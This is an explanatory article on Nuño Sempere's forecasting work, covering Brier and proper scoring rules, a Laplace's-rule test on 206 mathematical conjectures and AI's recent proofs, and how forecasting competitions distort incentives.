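# Nuño Sempere on forecasting methods: base rates, scoring incentives and questions about AI

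## Who is Nuño Sempere, and how are forecasts made and scored?

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster and researcher who writes about when to trust forecasting methods. He practises judgmental forecasting, in which people study a possible event, such as a war, an election result or a product release, and estimate its probability. Several websites have collected these estimates from thousands of people, checked them against what happened, and ranked the forecasters by accuracy. Sempere competed unusually successfully on these sites and has also published detailed criticism of them.

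Sempere began forecasting on the sites Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, according to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion board of the effective altruism movement. He then did most of his forecasting with Samotsvety, a team he started mainly with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* page. At the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, he did research and programmed Metaforecast, a search tool for predictions from many platforms. He wrote many of his longer pieces during his time there, according to *Forecasting*, an index of his own writing. His forecasting newsletter gained a few thousand subscribers before he abandoned it, and he has recently restarted it. Profits from his consultancy, Shapley Maximizers, paid for the start of Sentinel, the organisation he now runs.

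Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophe, lists Sempere in its leadership and among the five members of its foresight team. Each week its software collects millions of news items, language models make a first selection, and the forecasters assign probabilities to some of what remains. In the roundup of 20 April 2026, for example, Sempere (2026) reported that the team estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack or cyber campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 25%.

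### The platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone who signs up can answer forecasting questions on many subjects and timescales. Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The tournament's best forecasters became known as superforecasters and turned professional in 2015, according to a company page copied on Longterm Wiki. The company still recruits from its public site, drawing on the top 2% of forecasters there, according to Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). "Superforecaster" is the company's trademark and refers to someone it has selected for top accuracy in its tournaments.

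The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, set up CSET-Foretell as a pilot project on technology and security. CSET states that the project became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions, in January 2022. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024), which RAND has since closed, leaving a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts, and 298 of the 409 published questions were scored.

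### The life of a forecasting question

In one question, which RAND lists with its end date, INFER asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5, the fifth generation of its language model, to the general public in 2023.

A question like this usually stands in for a vaguer one, such as how fast AI is advancing. Turning the vague idea into a question whose answer people can check is called operationalization. The wording about GPT-5 appears to exclude an improved GPT-4, a preview for a few chosen companies, and a release on 2 January 2024. Larger subjects need several questions. According to CSET, its staff broke down "What is the future of the DOD-Silicon Valley relationship?" (the DOD is the US Department of Defense) into measurable parts for the crowd to forecast. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) sets out the method for policymakers.

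Much of drafting a question is imagining how its rules could fail. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to consider how the criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to decide later, though it makes exceptions for important ones. Only the site's administrators can make the final decision, and the question's author has no say in it.

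Once the question opens, forecasters enter their probabilities. On Metaculus they drag a slider to a number between 0.1% and 99.9%, and they can change it when news arrives. Many start with historical data. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a small tournament at RAND, said in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that he first uses such data to establish a base rate and then builds quantitative models.

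A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. Sempere's 2023 post *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a person thinking of founding a startup. That person could look up how often startups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind succeed, how often their friends' startups have succeeded, or how often they have succeeded at things in general. To use invented figures, if 10 of 100 startups succeeded, and 4 of the 10 founded by friends did, the base rate is 10% or 40%, depending on the reference class. The friends may resemble the founder more closely, but ten cases is a very small sample. Sempere would add what forecasters call the inside view, which means splitting the path to success into steps and giving each step a probability. For example, three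 steps with chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, give an overall chance of 10%.

Sentinel's cyberattack forecast has the same problem. Its forecasters cited three past cases above $15 billion, the email worms Klez, Sobig and Mydoom. If that list is complete, the base rate is three in about 25 years, or 12% a year, close to the 14% they gave. But all three appeared between 2001 and 2004, so a reference class limited to the last twenty years would contain no cases.

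The platform then combines the individual forecasts into one number. On Metaculus, this number is called the community prediction, and it is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, the plain median is 3%, while the average is about 10% because the high forecast pulls it up. The extra weight on recent forecasts matters for a question with a deadline. A forecast from December 2023 was a better guide than one from that spring because it was made after months had passed without a GPT-5.

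Resolving a question means deciding, once the outcome is known, that the answer is yes, no or a given number. The GPT-5 question ended on 1 January 2024, and the answer was no because OpenAI did not release the model until August 2025. In RAND's records, one forecaster has a relative Brier score of −0.000163 for the question. Readers need to understand the ordinary Brier score before they can interpret this one.

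### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The platform averages a forecaster's scores over many questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

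A simpler scoring rule without squaring can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the correct answer, so that 80% on an event that happens earns 0.8, and higher is better. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states a probability p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

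Under the Brier score she does best by telling the truth. Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. The event happens with probability q and costs her (1 − p)², and it fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs her p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q, which is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she says. It is a square, so it can never fall below zero, and it reaches zero only at p = q. A rule with this property, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule. For a true probability of 70% the two rules compare like this:

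| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected score under the simple rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Even a perfect forecaster cannot reduce the second term, q(1 − q). Their expected score is still 0.25 on a fair coin and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance, so a low average may only mean that the questions were easy. In *Sentinel*, a description of their own organisation, Sempere and his co-founder Rai Sur (writing as rai and NunoSempere, 2025) gave the team's Brier score as 0.1777 and said it was unclear what to compare it with, since they do not select questions for difficulty.

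The relative Brier score is a partial remedy. It subtracts the crowd's Brier score on a question from the forecaster's own, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. The score of −0.000163 on the GPT-5 question was a win by a very small margin. Metaculus has a similar measure, the Peer score, where higher is better and the average across all forecasters on a question is zero.

Luck is harder to remove. Suppose each event in a long series has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while a rival always says 60%. By the formula above, the first forecaster's score will be better by an average of 0.1² = 0.01 per question. On any single question, though, her score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. She needs about 340 independent questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling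 out chance. RAND and its predecessors scored 298 questions over the whole life of their platform. Competitions of that size can reveal large differences in skill, but not one this small.

### Sempere's record

Sempere's own results are much better than typical. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives his score on Good Judgment Open, as of May 2023, as 0.206 against a median of 0.29. Good Judgment Open adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 there rather than 0.25. On INFER, he finished second in the 2021 season and ranked second of all time as of February 2024.

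The team, Samotsvety, did better still. It won the 2020 season of CSET-Foretell with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and the 2021 season with −3.259 against −0.889. The platform's "Pro Forecasters" group reached −0.267 in 2021. CSET-Foretell added up relative scores across questions, as Sempere and Lawsen mention, so a total grows with the number of questions answered as well as with skill. The 2021 scores therefore don't mean that Samotsvety's forecasts were nearly four times as accurate, but luck is still unlikely to explain two wins by such margins.

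The paper in which they mention this criticizes Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, and one of its two authors was a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus at the time. They knew from experience what a competitor gains by misstating a probability. The best evidence for Sempere's skill therefore comes from scoring systems that he considers flawed.

Sempere's criticism concerns the assumptions behind the proof above. The proof assumes that the forecaster already has a probability q, which usually comes from past frequencies. In 2023 he began an experiment, meant to run for years, to test Laplace's rule, a simple way of using those frequencies, on 206 mathematical conjectures. The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, but competitions award ranks and prizes, and he and Lawsen examined whether those still reward honesty. Finally, the procedure needs a question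 with a checkable answer and preferably some comparable past cases. In the 2023 post, Sempere doubts that AI offers many of either. He reports that Yagudin knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A forecaster could reasonably give each of them a different date.

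## Can past frequencies alone give useful probabilities?

Before he turned to mathematics, Sempere estimated how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever gone through a discontinuity, meaning a burst of progress far ahead of the earlier trend. He found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of the 50, including aviation, radar, printing and the transistor, which gives a base rate of 24%.

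His lower estimate, 8%, is partly a guess. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had investigated trends that people suggested as possible discontinuities. In 32% of them, it found a large jump that was robust to the method of measurement. Sempere assumed that about a third of his 12 cases would pass the same test, which leaves 4 of 50, but he did not say which four.

The other figures in the post are consistent. Sempere counted 12 big discontinuities, 9 medium ones, 11 small ones and 18 technologies with probably none, for a total of 50. The counts in an early version added up to 60, which he corrected after a reader noticed. Even if every judgement is right, a sample of 50 is small, and the usual 95% interval around 12 in 50 runs from about 14% to 37%.

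A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study objected that some entries, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad category can easily contain one discontinuity even if discontinuities are rare. To use invented figures, suppose a category contains 20 independent technologies, each with a 1.4% chance of a big discontinuity. The category then has about a 25% chance of containing at least one, which would be far too high an estimate for any single technology.

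Sempere replied by splitting his data into broad and narrow categories, and big discontinuities made up 24% of each. The objection still has some force. His percentages fit 5 cases out of 21 for the broad categories and 7 out of 29 for the narrow ones, and a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed in samples this small. Medium discontinuities were also more common in the broad categories, at 29% against 10%, as the commenter would have predicted.

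The yearly rate is even less certain. Sempere left out printing and measured the time from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a discontinuity at all. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. For AI, he settled on a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if there is one, and said he had not reached these numbers "in a principled way".

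### Laplace's rule

The record of an unsolved conjecture is even less informative, because it contains only failures. Zero successes in n years gives a plain frequency of 0%, which is clearly too low as a probability. Laplace's rule gives a probability above zero.

Let p be the unknown chance that someone solves the problem in a given year, and assume that p is the same every year. Laplace's starting point is a uniform prior, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Now suppose that n years have passed and S of them were successes. If p were the true value, the probability of that record would be proportional to p^S(1 − p)^(n−S), so each value of p gets that weight. The probability of success next year is the weighted average of p:

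∫p^(S+1)(1 − p)^(n−S) dp ÷ ∫p^S(1 − p)^(n−S) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of p^a(1 − p)^b over that range is a!b!/(a+b+1)!, and after cancelling, the ratio is

(S + 1)/(n + 2)

For a problem with no successes so far, this is 1/(n + 2). The chance that it stays open next year is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, n goes up by one, and the chance for the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Over k years these fractions multiply, and nearly everything cancels to leave (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of a solution within k years is the remainder:

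k/(n + k + 1)

| Years open so far | Solved within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 16.4% |
| 164 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The first row gives a famous new conjecture a 50% chance of being solved in its first year, an estimate few people would accept. Forecasters can correct for this by adding pseudo-counts, which are imaginary past successes or failures that reflect what they already know. With 18 imaginary years of failure, the first-year chance falls from 1/2 to 1/20, or 5%. The chance for a problem that has been open for 20 years falls from 4.5% to 2.5%, but for one open for 164 years it hardly changes, because the real record outweighs the imaginary one.

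### The 206 conjectures

A forecaster could instead model how hard each conjecture is and how many mathematicians work on it. Sempere thought this modelling was tricky and sometimes ambiguous, while Laplace's rule was simple and perhaps more robust. To test the rule, he listed the 206 conjectures with the years mathematicians posed them. In a January 2023 post, he said he would check after three, five and ten years how many had been solved.

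In *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, Sempere (2022) took conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics as of 1 November 2022. He dropped those with too little Wikipedia coverage to determine their date or outcome, and skipped the section on combinatorial games and many short conjectures about primes. Where several problems were equivalent, he used the date of the oldest version. Any conjecture found to have been solved before November 2022 would be removed from the dataset rather than counted as a success.

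In *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, Sempere ran a simulation to turn 206 separate probabilities into a forecast of the total number solved. For each conjecture, the program drew a random number to decide whether it was solved. It then counted the solutions, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times.

| Years from November 2022 | Average number solved | 90% interval | 98% interval |
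|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

Sempere promised to become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields if the count fell outside the 99% interval, but he never published one. His code takes the 1st and 99th percentiles, which contain 98% of the simulated counts, so "99%" was probably a slip. A true 99% interval for three years would run from roughly 3 to 19.

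More importantly, the three-year test is easy to pass. If the rule's probabilities were twice the true ones, the real average would be 5.4 solutions instead of 10.7, but the count would still fall between 4 and 18 nearly 80% of the time.

A serious rival estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, regardless of their age. That gives each conjecture about a 0.7% chance of being resolved per year, or roughly 4 of the 206 resolved in three years, 7 in five and 14 in ten. The three-year figure is at the very bottom of Sempere's 98% interval and the ten-year figure is well below it, so results over time should help distinguish the two estimates. AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distort its data. Sempere, who learned of the work from a commenter, found it odd that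 the dataset seemed to contain no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020.

He also suggested a way to get an answer without waiting. Someone could take Wikipedia's list from 2015, choose pseudo-counts that fit the number of problems solved by 2018, and see whether they predict the number solved by 2022. He did not run this test himself because it would take too long and he was already "pretty fed up" after building the first dataset.

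### Objections to the experiment

One commenter asked why a year should count as one trial, when a day or a month would work as well. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show how much this choice can matter. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and two seismologists want the chance that the next ten will also be quiet. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3, or 67%. Byron treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because, before looking at any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a prior probability of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11.

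For old conjectures, the choice of time unit makes little difference. If a problem has been open for 20 years, the chance of a solution in the next 12 months is 4.5% when the unit is a year and 12/(240 + 12 + 1), or 4.7%, when the unit is a month. (Sempere's reply gave 4.8% for the monthly calculation because he left out the small drop in the chance after each failed month.) The commenter withdrew the objection after realizing that the conjectures had already been open for some time.

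Dividing time into ever smaller units gives a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. With d trials a year, the chance of a solution within the next k years, after n years without one, is dk/(dn + dk + 1), which approaches k/(n + k) as d grows. This agrees with Sevilla and Erdil, who put the chance of no success in the next t years, after T years without one, at (1 + t/T)^−1. For the 20-year-old problem, the formula gives 4.8% for one year and 13% for three. It still has the other main weakness of Laplace's rule, an imaginary success that makes both too optimistic about an event that should take a long time and that people have not been watching for long.

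Another objection is that the rule's success in mathematics would be little evidence that it works in other fields. The commenter's example was human life expectancy, where the rule fails badly. It gives a newborn a 50% chance of dying within a year and an 80-year-old a 1/82 (1.2%) chance, although the risk of death rises steeply through old age. Under Laplace's rule, every year of survival lowers the estimated risk. That makes sense for conjectures if the easy ones are resolved early and the hard ones remain, but a forecaster has to know this about the field before choosing the rule. Sempere had proposed repeating the test on other topics. In the discussion he said he now liked the rule "a bit less", because it may miss the inner structure of whatever it is predicting.

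The most consequential objection is to the intervals, because Sempere's simulation treats the conjectures as independent, like 206 separate coin tosses. A new method or tool can help with many problems at once, so a commenter compared the experiment to a single draw rather than 206. Sempere agreed, though he still expected to learn something from it.

Suppose, for example, that in 2022 there was a 20% chance that a powerful new tool would soon arrive. Mathematicians would solve an average of 42 of the conjectures in five years with the tool and 11 without it. The overall average would be 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 11 = 17.2, the same as in Sempere's simulation. But the count would fall outside his 90% interval of 11 to 24 more than half the time. Most of these misses would be slightly below the interval, and the rest would be far above it.

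### What mathematicians and AI have solved since

The three-year check is overdue. The period in Sempere's code started in November 2022, so it ended in November 2025, or in January 2026 if counted from the date of the post. He does not appear to have published a result.

Mathematicians settled some well-known problems in that time. Between 2023 and 2025, they found a single tile that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and they disproved the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in analysis and the bunkbed conjecture in probability theory. Each result counts only if the problem was on Wikipedia's list in November 2022 and passed Sempere's filters. These three examples are too few to show whether the total reached 4 or 10.7.

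In 2026, after the three-year period had ended, AI began to solve such problems in quick succession. *ConjectureBench*, a collection of open problems from Bespoke Labs, reports two cases. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. In the same year, Sendov's conjecture, about the roots of polynomials, was proved with GPT-5.6, and an internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem.

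The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

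At the start of 2023 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for about 164 years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 5/170 (2.9%) chance of being solved within five years. The rule gave about 5.6% for the Jacobian conjecture and about 9% for the cycle double cover conjecture.

None of these successes refutes the rule by itself. The rule implies that one in 34 problems as old as the Riemann hypothesis will be solved within five years. Across the 206 conjectures, it implies about 17 solutions in that time, mostly to problems that each had a low chance of being solved. The most surprising success, picked out afterwards, will therefore always have had a low probability. The proof does not favour the rival estimate either, since a half-life of 100 years gives the Riemann hypothesis a similar chance, 3.4% over five years.

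The main difficulty is that so many problems were solved in one year, and for a shared reason. Once a model is good enough to prove one hard conjecture, people can use it on hundreds of others. Laplace's rule can't take this into account, because its only input is the number of years without a solution. Between 2022 and early 2026, while AI was getting better at mathematics, the rule's yearly probability of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis fell slightly, from 1/166 to 1/169. The long record of failure came from human mathematicians working without such tools, and the assumption that p, the chance of a solution, stays the same every year no longer held. In his study of technologies, Sempere had noted that his estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

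The next check is due in November 2027, and a count above 27 would exceed Sempere's 98% interval. If the rule failed, he planned to add pseudo-counts, choosing the number that would have made the three-year forecast correct and then testing it on the later forecasts. AI makes this adjustment risky. Suppose that only five of the conjectures had been solved by November 2025. Matching that result would require adding roughly 66 imaginary years of failure for each conjecture, which would lower the five-year forecast from 17 solutions to about 8 while AI was making solutions more frequent.

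## Do forecasting competitions reward honest probabilities?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score on each question she answers by entering the probability she believes. But competitions also let her choose which questions to answer and when, and they give titles or money to whoever finishes near the top. Sempere and Lawsen's 2020 post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, describes several problems this can cause. Their 2021 paper adds proofs and simulations, and identifies a flaw in Good Judgment Open's scoring that the post does not mention.

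### Problems that arise even with honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 and wants to keep it low. If an event's true probability is q, her best possible expected score is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 10% and 90% and higher in between. She should therefore expect any question in that range to worsen her average, even if she knows the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen it whatever happens. For example, a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does. The better her average, the wider the range of uncertain questions she has reason to avoid, and those may be the ones on which people most need her help.

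Comparing her score with the crowd's does not solve this. If the crowd says 5% and she knows that the event won't happen, she can say 0% and beat the crowd by 0.05², or 0.0025. (Sempere and Lawsen give half that figure.) They observed that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 per question, so this perfect forecast would worsen her average. The problem disappears if the platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, as CSET-Foretell did.

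Adding up scores encourages people to answer questions they know nothing about. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third forecaster copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40 (lower is better), while she scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they average 0.20 and she scores 0.16. She beats their average by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of their forecasts. This works if the platform compares her score with the average of the other forecasters' scores. If it compares her score with that of their average forecast, copying earns zero.

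One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 there within a few months by copying the community median. Later figures support this. In its report on a 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus noted that the community prediction had ranked in the top ten of its global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Copying also makes the community prediction slower to react to news, because people who copy rarely update. Sempere and Lawsen saw some benefit in it, since beginners who start from the median and adjust it a little get practice and may make the median more accurate.

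Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that a forecaster can also improve a plain average of her daily Brier scores by waiting for more news before her first forecast, because the average starts with that forecast. They propose strictly proper rules that give later errors more weight.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing information, because explaining their reasoning helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. They suspected that this incentive kept the rates low, but they had no other rates to compare them with, and the time it takes to write comments could also explain them. Their best evidence is a report from a top-ten forecaster who commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, after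 realizing that "it's better for me not to share".

A competitor could go further and publish false information. Sempere and Lawsen do not consider this an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but they describe suspected cases on PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017 an outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the pollsters probably cared more about trolling the press than about making money.

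### Why prizes favour risk

In all these cases the forecaster still reports what she believes, but a prize for the top few places gives her a reason not to. Suppose a contest has one question and one prize, the true probability is 60%, and all 30 of her rivals report 60%. If she also reports 60%, she has a 1 in 31 chance of winning the tie. If she reports 61%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, but she has a 60% chance of winning outright, because she wins whenever the event happens.

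Real rivals disagree with one another, and most contests have more questions, so the gain from distorting a forecast is usually much smaller. To estimate it, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numerical questions and 30 rivals, who misjudged both the centre and the spread of the possible answers. A forecaster who knew the true distribution for every question and reported it honestly finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

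They ran 5,000 simulated tournaments for each combination of distortions, so each percentage has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gain from distorting one question is too large to be noise, although choosing the best of many combinations exaggerates it a little. The further 1.1 points from distorting a second question could easily be due to chance.

In a simulation with ten yes/no questions, honest, skilled forecasters reached the top five least often. They did worse than even the unskilled group, whose larger errors made their scores more variable. Skilled forecasters who answered the question closest to 50% with either 0% or 100% reached the top five most often.

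More questions should reduce the role of luck. Sempere and Lawsen found that the incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions. But when they simulated 100 players and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five only about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for some players whose forecasts were slightly off-centre.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a competition won by the highest score cannot guarantee honesty, however many questions it has. In their example, a forecaster who is far ahead gains by giving probabilities closer to 50% than she believes. She knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she says 90% every time, she beats them when more than 70% of the events happen, and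 saying 70% instead lowers that threshold to 60%. The benefit is tiny, since honest forecasts would already win more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two competitors will be roughly honest if neither expects to be far ahead and both are sufficiently unsure about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's score

The largest distortion in the paper arises even without a prize. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used a time-weighted Brier score, which averages a forecaster's score over the time a question was open. If an event happens after two weeks, those two weeks make up the whole average. If it never happens and the question runs for a year, they make up only 2/52 of it. A low early forecast therefore hurts a forecaster's average much more when it is wrong than a high one does.

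Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and cannot happen later, and the question otherwise runs for a year. A forecaster enters p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, changes it to 0%. For simplicity, let the event come at the end of the two weeks if it comes at all. Her expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

Her expected score is lowest when 0.1(1 − p) = 0.0346p, which gives p = 0.1/0.1346, or 74%. Entering 74% instead of the 10% she believes improves her expected score from 0.081 to 0.026.

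More generally, if the true probability is t and the early period is a fraction f of the planned length, the best opening report is

t/(t + (1 − t)f)

This approaches 100% as f shrinks, however small t is. Sempere and Lawsen give the extreme example of an event with a 1% chance and an early period of one day in two years, and calculate the best report as 99.86%. They appear to have put 1 into the formula instead of 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%, so they are wrong to conclude that this forecaster should enter 100%, but the rule still rewards reporting a 1% chance as 88%.

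When they contacted Good Judgment, the company replied that it already knew about the problem. It said it had told IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the original tournament, but other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said its superforecasters used an in-house platform with a proper scoring rule. That protects the forecasts it sells, but the company was still recruiting from a public site with the flawed rule.

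The flaw in the scoring rule could also have made extremizing, which means moving a probability closer to 0% or 100%, look better than it was. The Good Judgment Project extremized its combined forecasts when it won the IARPA tournament, turning 70% into 85%, for example. There is a good reason to extremize, because when several people lean towards yes on different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than their average forecast suggests.

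Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and can only happen halfway through the question period. Under the time-weighted rule, the best report for the first half is 75%, with an expected score of 0.15 against 0.168 for an honest 60% (lower is better). Under the ordinary Brier score, 75% would be the worse forecast, at 0.2625 against 0.24. In their other example, where the probability falls gradually over several days, extremizing improves the score by only about 4% (they calculate 6%).

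Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the effect on the project's findings was small. Superforecasters' median forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of any other research team, so an unfair advantage of 10% or 20% would not have changed the winner.

### Do forecasters take advantage?

The results on easy questions, copying and early resolution are proofs, while the figures for top-three prizes come from simulations. Neither shows how people behave, and there is little direct evidence about that.

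Sempere and Lawsen's main example from Good Judgment Open is a question asking whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand by 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's early probabilities were too high, as the flawed scoring rule would encourage. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so Laplace's rule gives about a 7% chance of his leaving within the question's 182 days. But protesters in Bangkok were demanding his resignation when the question opened, which could by itself explain the high forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen did not think forecasters were exaggerating on purpose. Forecasters might instead learn from their scores that high early forecasts do well, or those who already make such forecasts might rank highest.

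A few forecasters have admitted to playing for points. On CSET-Foretell, a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies could resolve early only as a yes. Sempere's teammate Misha Yagudin commented that a yes would earn him many points, while a no was years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". These cases show that some skilled competitors respond to the incentives, but not how many do or how much they distort the crowd's forecast.

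### Remedies and their costs

A simple way to fix the flaw in the time-weighted score is to weight each day by the planned length of the question. In the example above, the first two weeks would then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happened, and the best report would again be 10%. But a forecaster would earn little from a question that ends early, even if she was right. This surprised so many new Metaculus users that the site added an explanation to its FAQ.

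Prizes are harder to fix. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that a forecaster gains by raising her expected score instead of gambling on first place. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, she has little reason to do more than copy the crowd, and if it rises too steeply, she has a reason to gamble again. Organizers rarely use such mechanisms, according to Monroe and colleagues. Even with a lottery, a forecaster who can advertise a first place to build her reputation still has a reason to gamble for it. Keeping the winners anonymous would help, but organizers might then have to offer more money.

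Adding questions reduces the role of luck but creates more work for everyone. Organizers can stop forecasters from picking easy questions by requiring them to answer every question, or by using the community median for any they skip. The second option doesn't reward whoever forecasts first.

A platform could encourage people to share information by paying a group for the accuracy of its joint forecast. Members would then have a reason to help one another, but not outsiders, and each would receive only part of the benefit of her own work. The platform could also separate the people who gather information from those who forecast, but forecasters would still gain by hiding useful comments from each other.

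Sempere and Lawsen's most ambitious proposal is a collaborative scoring rule, which rewards a forecaster for both her own accuracy and the crowd's, measured against a starting forecast from the organizers. The rule works only if her payment depends directly on this score. If forecasters split a fixed prize instead, helping a rival again costs them money. The organizers therefore can't set the total prize in advance, which makes the rule unattractive to funders.

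### What the platforms do now

Metaculus announced a fix for the early-resolution problem in *New scoring system* (2016), long before Sempere and Lawsen published their paper, and they acknowledge that the site handles the problem correctly. Metaculus still averages scores over a question's whole planned life, counting zero for any time after an early resolution.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and paid prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. Forecasters with a negative sum receive nothing. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied the rule to past tournaments and found that it would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous rule. Easy questions no longer help anyone, because if everyone forecasts 99.9%, everyone's Peer score is zero.

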